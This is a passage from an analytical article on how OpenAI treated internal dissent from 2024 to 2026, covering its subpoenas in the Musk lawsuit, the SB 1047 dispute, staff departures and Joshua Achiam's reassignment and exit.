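In 2024, OpenAI confirmed the problem with its exit agreements, apologized, and released most of its former employees within about a week. In 2025, it took no equivalent steps over the subpoenas. thezvi wrote that Kwon was "repeatedly doing the opposite" of what the company had done in 2024.

The two situations differed in ways that probably mattered. The exit agreements had harmed OpenAI's own staff, whom it needed to keep, while the subpoenas targeted outsiders who were trying to block its restructuring. OpenAI was also still fighting Musk in court, and admitting that it had abused discovery might have helped him. An apology would therefore have been risky, but the requests were still broad.

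The subpoenas seem to have lapsed. Kwon wrote that Encode's lawyer had said some documents did not exist and had refused to provide others, and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he concluded. The Future of Life Institute had received its subpoena only eight days earlier. Kwon described the exchanges between the lawyers as civil, but Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. If Calvin is right, Encode never had the negotiation that Kwon said would narrow the requests.

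No published account describes OpenAI withdrawing or formally narrowing any of the subpoenas, asking a court to enforce one, or apologizing to a recipient. When Lapowsky asked about the subpoenas in early 2026, the company referred her to Kwon's thread, where he had called them "a routine step in litigation".

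## 2024 to 2026: how OpenAI dealt with dissent, and what became of Achiam

Kwon had cited the 2024 fight over SB 1047 as proof that OpenAI's staff were free to disagree with the company. The example is accurate but narrower than he suggested.

### The SB 1047 letter

OpenAI fought SB 1047 hard. Lapowsky writes that the company reportedly paused plans for more office space in San Francisco while it pressed Newsom to veto the bill, though OpenAI would not comment. The opposition surprised some longtime staff, who thought the bill required fairly little of AI developers. In early September 2024, a group of them signed the open letter to Newsom supporting the bill.

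OpenAI employees publicly contradicted the company on a major bill, with Kwon's permission, and there is no report that any of them suffered for it. The timing may have helped, because the exit agreements had become public less than four months earlier and punishing these employees would have looked terrible.

Two former employees, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith", Fortune (2024) reported. Accusing the company of arguing dishonestly was much more serious than backing a bill it opposed, as the staff letter did.

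In October 2025, Kwon described staff as free to "express their takes on regulation". Achiam's complaint was about the company's legal tactics, which that permission did not clearly cover. Someone who had signed the 2024 letter without trouble could still have wondered what would happen to an employee who criticized those tactics.

The letter also didn't move OpenAI, which got the veto it wanted.

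### Unease about the policy team

Lehane took over OpenAI's global policy work in August 2024 from Anna Makanju, who had led a friendlier effort to explain the company to governments. OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed SB 1047 before Lehane took the job, so his arrival can't fully explain its harder line.

That October The New Yorker published a long profile of Lehane that described how he had helped the cryptocurrency industry defeat politicians who opposed it. One political operative in the profile characterized the industry's attitude to even mild critics as a threat to end their careers. A former OpenAI employee told Lapowsky that colleagues who read it were stunned, and recalled wondering why the company employed him. The same person said the policy team "had gone too far off leash" and was attacking bills that people at OpenAI supported. According to this account, Lehane's growing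 influence was one reason some safety-focused staff left.

Lapowsky interviewed 18 people for the article, including lawmakers, political figures and former colleagues of Lehane, several of whom greatly admire him. The account of unease inside OpenAI rests mainly on the one former employee, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. The staff letter on SB 1047 supports part of that account by showing that a group of employees disagreed with the policy team. It is much less clear how many of them objected to Lehane himself.

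OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, answered that the company valued technical staff's input and relied on it to form its policy positions. She declined to discuss individual departures.

Two of those departures were about what researchers could publish. Miles Brundage, a longtime policy researcher, left in October 2024 and wrote on Substack that the constraints on publishing "have become too much". In December 2025 WIRED reported that at least two more researchers had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, who had worked on OpenAI's economic research, expressed concern in his farewell message that the company was stifling the team and turning it into an advocacy arm.

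Bourgeois called the economic team's analysis rigorous and credited Lehane with pushing to hire Aaron Chatterji as chief economist. This is an odd reply to Cunningham's complaint, because if the head of lobbying helps choose the chief economist, researchers have some reason to worry about their independence, however good the economist is.

Neither Brundage nor Cunningham is known to have left over the subpoenas, and Brundage left ten months before the first known one. In Kwon's example, OpenAI let staff sign a letter about a bill, but these two cases show that some of its researchers felt they could not publish their own findings. This tension is not unique to OpenAI. Lapowsky mentions Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who posted a goodbye message about how hard it was to let values govern actions.

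### From mission alignment to chief futurist

Achiam stayed at OpenAI after his thread. Four months later, in February 2026, Platformer reported that the company had recently disbanded the mission alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

This sounds like a demotion, and *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, treats it as one. It calls the new job a post in name only and says Achiam no longer had the right to review new products before their release, but gives no source for either statement. Platformer describes the old team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission, which is quite different from approving products. The Yicai article also reports OpenAI's position that the team's members were still doing similar work.

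In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam gave his new goal as "studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". He had one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and the intelligence community. At an online event on February 26, transcribed in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Achiam called the role "novel and experimental". He hoped he and Pruet would publish an essay about every two weeks on how AI might affect society, the economy, science or security.

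Much of this was not new to him. He told the audience that as head of mission alignment he had concentrated on international security, on how charities could use AI to help people, and on risks that existing safety frameworks might miss. All of that fits under his new title of "futurist", but the title doesn't cover the team's other responsibility, which was to make sure that OpenAI's own operations were consistent with its mission.

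Achiam still saw himself as doing some of that. He said a good week included joining OpenAI's discussions about how its technology would be used, where he would "advocate for something that's in the public interest". This is close to the "public advocate" role he had claimed in October, but he now had less institutional backing because he no longer led a team whose purpose was the mission. He called what he offered his "two cents".

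Even after the October thread, OpenAI's global affairs department, which Lehane ran, helped Achiam find an audience. The department's newsletter introduced him as chief futurist and, in the same issue, promoted a paper on AI and international security that he had written with several colleagues, including Makanju. A member of the department's staff also interviewed him at the February event.

### Testimony for OpenAI

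On May 13, 2026, the last day of testimony on liability, Achiam testified in Musk's lawsuit, the case in which OpenAI had issued the subpoenas. Musk wanted the defendants to pay up to $134 billion, which he said should go to OpenAI's charity, and wanted the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

After telling the story of his golden jackass trophy, Achiam praised both men. Piedmont Exedra reports that he said they worked unbelievably hard and that the company was deeply committed to safety and its mission. He had praised OpenAI just as warmly in his October thread.

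In a short cross-examination, Alexandra Eynon, one of Musk's lawyers, got Achiam to acknowledge his equity. Piedmont Exedra mentions no question about the thread. This is a little surprising, because Musk's side could have made good use of a senior OpenAI employee's warning that the company might become a frightening power. Perhaps Eynon thought the equity was enough to make the jury doubt him, or did not want to draw attention to his remark that Musk was out to get OpenAI.

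The jury was due to begin deliberating the following Monday. Its verdict would be advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers said she would very likely follow it. Altman and Brockman were still at the company in August, when Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described Brockman as taking a larger part in running it.

### Departure

On July 7, 2026, Achiam announced that he would leave at the end of the month, after almost nine years. He gave no specific reason, but 吕 reports that he said he had been thinking about leaving for a long time. Achiam wrote that the whole world now knew the "secret" of what AI could become, so it seemed possible to pursue the mission outside the leading laboratories too.

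The Yicai article nevertheless presents his exit as part of a conflict between safety and business at OpenAI. It groups him with others who left, including Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a team on controlling very advanced AI. Many people who worked on safety had indeed left. By mid-August, according to Axios, they also included Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

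But many people who did not work on safety had also left. In about a month, OpenAI also lost chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, and Altman's deputy Fidji Simo, who had been on leave for health reasons. Axios attributed the changes mostly to strategy ahead of an expected stock market listing, and one of its sources called them an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Nobody quoted in the article applies that description to Achiam in particular or mentions the subpoenas. Because so many people left for such different reasons, Achiam's departure nine months after he criticized the company is weak evidence that the two were connected.

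On his last day, Achiam sent everyone at OpenAI a message, which thezvi reproduces in *AI #179 Part 2*. It doesn't mention the subpoenas. Achiam asked his colleagues not to let the wealthy and powerful distract them from the "all" in "all of humanity", and said he had just made a major gift to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. He rejected the idea that OpenAI had to choose between progress and safety. thezvi thought the message was excellent but was disappointed that it left out or played down the risk of AI destroying humanity.

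The last part of Achiam's message is closest to his October thread. He wrote that the power concentrated at OpenAI, and especially at the foundation that controls it, would be "like the power of a state", so OpenAI needed more accountability than an ordinary company. He wanted OpenAI to become more democratic and "more beholden to the consent of the governed". He admitted there was no roadmap for this and called it an ideal.

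In October, Achiam had put his hope in employees who speak up. Now he wanted everyone affected by OpenAI's work to eventually have some way to weigh in, which would include people outside the company, whom it could not fire. Calvin or Johnston could have used this argument against the subpoenas, though Achiam did not make that connection.

### Was it safe to speak up?

The best evidence that OpenAI's staff can criticize it safely is that Achiam kept a senior job there for more than nine months after his thread, and the company continued to present him to the public.

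Other signs of tolerance are weaker. In late July 2026, a reporter quoted by thezvi noted that Altman had called an employee petition about pacing AI development "very important". But the reporter also said that OpenAI had helped draft the petition's language, so signing it was hardly an act of defiance. In August, the company started a blog whose posts generally give their writers' views rather than its own, according to Ball (2026) in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, but employees are unlikely to use a company blog to criticize the company's lawyers.

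Achiam was also a senior figure who could testify about Musk from memory, and OpenAI would have been foolish to fall out with him a few months before the trial. There is no evidence that anyone there reasoned this way, but a recently hired engineer who posted the same thread could not have counted on the same protection.

Only the order of events connects Achiam's thread to the reorganization that ended his team four months later. Platformer, which broke the news of the reorganization, draws no link between them. Achiam's words about "a risk to my whole career" could support the view that he suffered for speaking out, but they were a prediction.

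OpenAI has also reorganized other safety work where no such thread could explain the change. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. According to Axios's summary, WIRED found that the teams responsible for aligning the company's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization. These reports don't rule out that somebody at OpenAI was annoyed with Achiam and acted on it, but they do mean that the end of his team needs no special explanation.

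There is a better case that his criticism had no effect. OpenAI did not apologize, and the people whom critics held responsible kept their positions. Kwon's responsibilities seem to have grown. A new Strategic Futures team, which works on frontier AI policy and internal governance, reports to him, according to Dean Ball's announcement on the Foundation for American Innovation's website.

OpenAI's behavior in another lawsuit suggests that the problem was wider than the Musk case. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, is suing the company over ChatGPT's part in his death. Lapowsky reports that OpenAI asked for mental health records for the extended family and for videos, eulogies or guest lists from the memorial service. OpenAI's lawyers are entitled to ask plaintiffs for more than they could ask of a bystander, but a request for a memorial's guest list is hard to reconcile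 with Achiam's warning about putting the little guy in the company's crosshairs. The requests may have come before his warning.

Even this calls for some caution, because discovery in the Musk case was closing by the time Achiam posted, leaving OpenAI little to withdraw. And if one of its lawyers later decided not to subpoena a small charity because of his thread, the public would not have heard about it.

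A commenter named Charles, whom thezvi quotes, offered a more ordinary explanation for Achiam's worry about his career. Employees everywhere are expected not to discuss their company's embarrassing internal matters publicly without permission, and Charles thought this norm reasonable. On this view, Achiam's worry doesn't reflect badly on OpenAI. thezvi agreed, and added that it would be "remarkable and rare" for someone in Achiam's position to speak so strongly and be confident that their employer wouldn't hold it against them. He also thought that, given OpenAI's past actions, Achiam was very obviously taking a risk.

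This is probably the right way to understand Achiam's opening line, since most managers at any company would be nervous about publicly criticizing its conduct in a lawsuit. But it doesn't show whether he was right to be nervous. It also fits less well with Lapowsky's anonymous source, who still feared retaliation after leaving OpenAI, when ordinary caution about an employer should mostly have ended. The source was talking about Lehane, though, and may have been more afraid of a famous political fighter than of a former employer.

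The silence of Achiam's colleagues is harder to interpret. Adler guessed that they did not know, but that can explain their silence only until Kwon posted the list of requests. After that, some may have agreed with Kwon, and others may have kept quiet because they saw that even the head of mission alignment thought he was risking his career.
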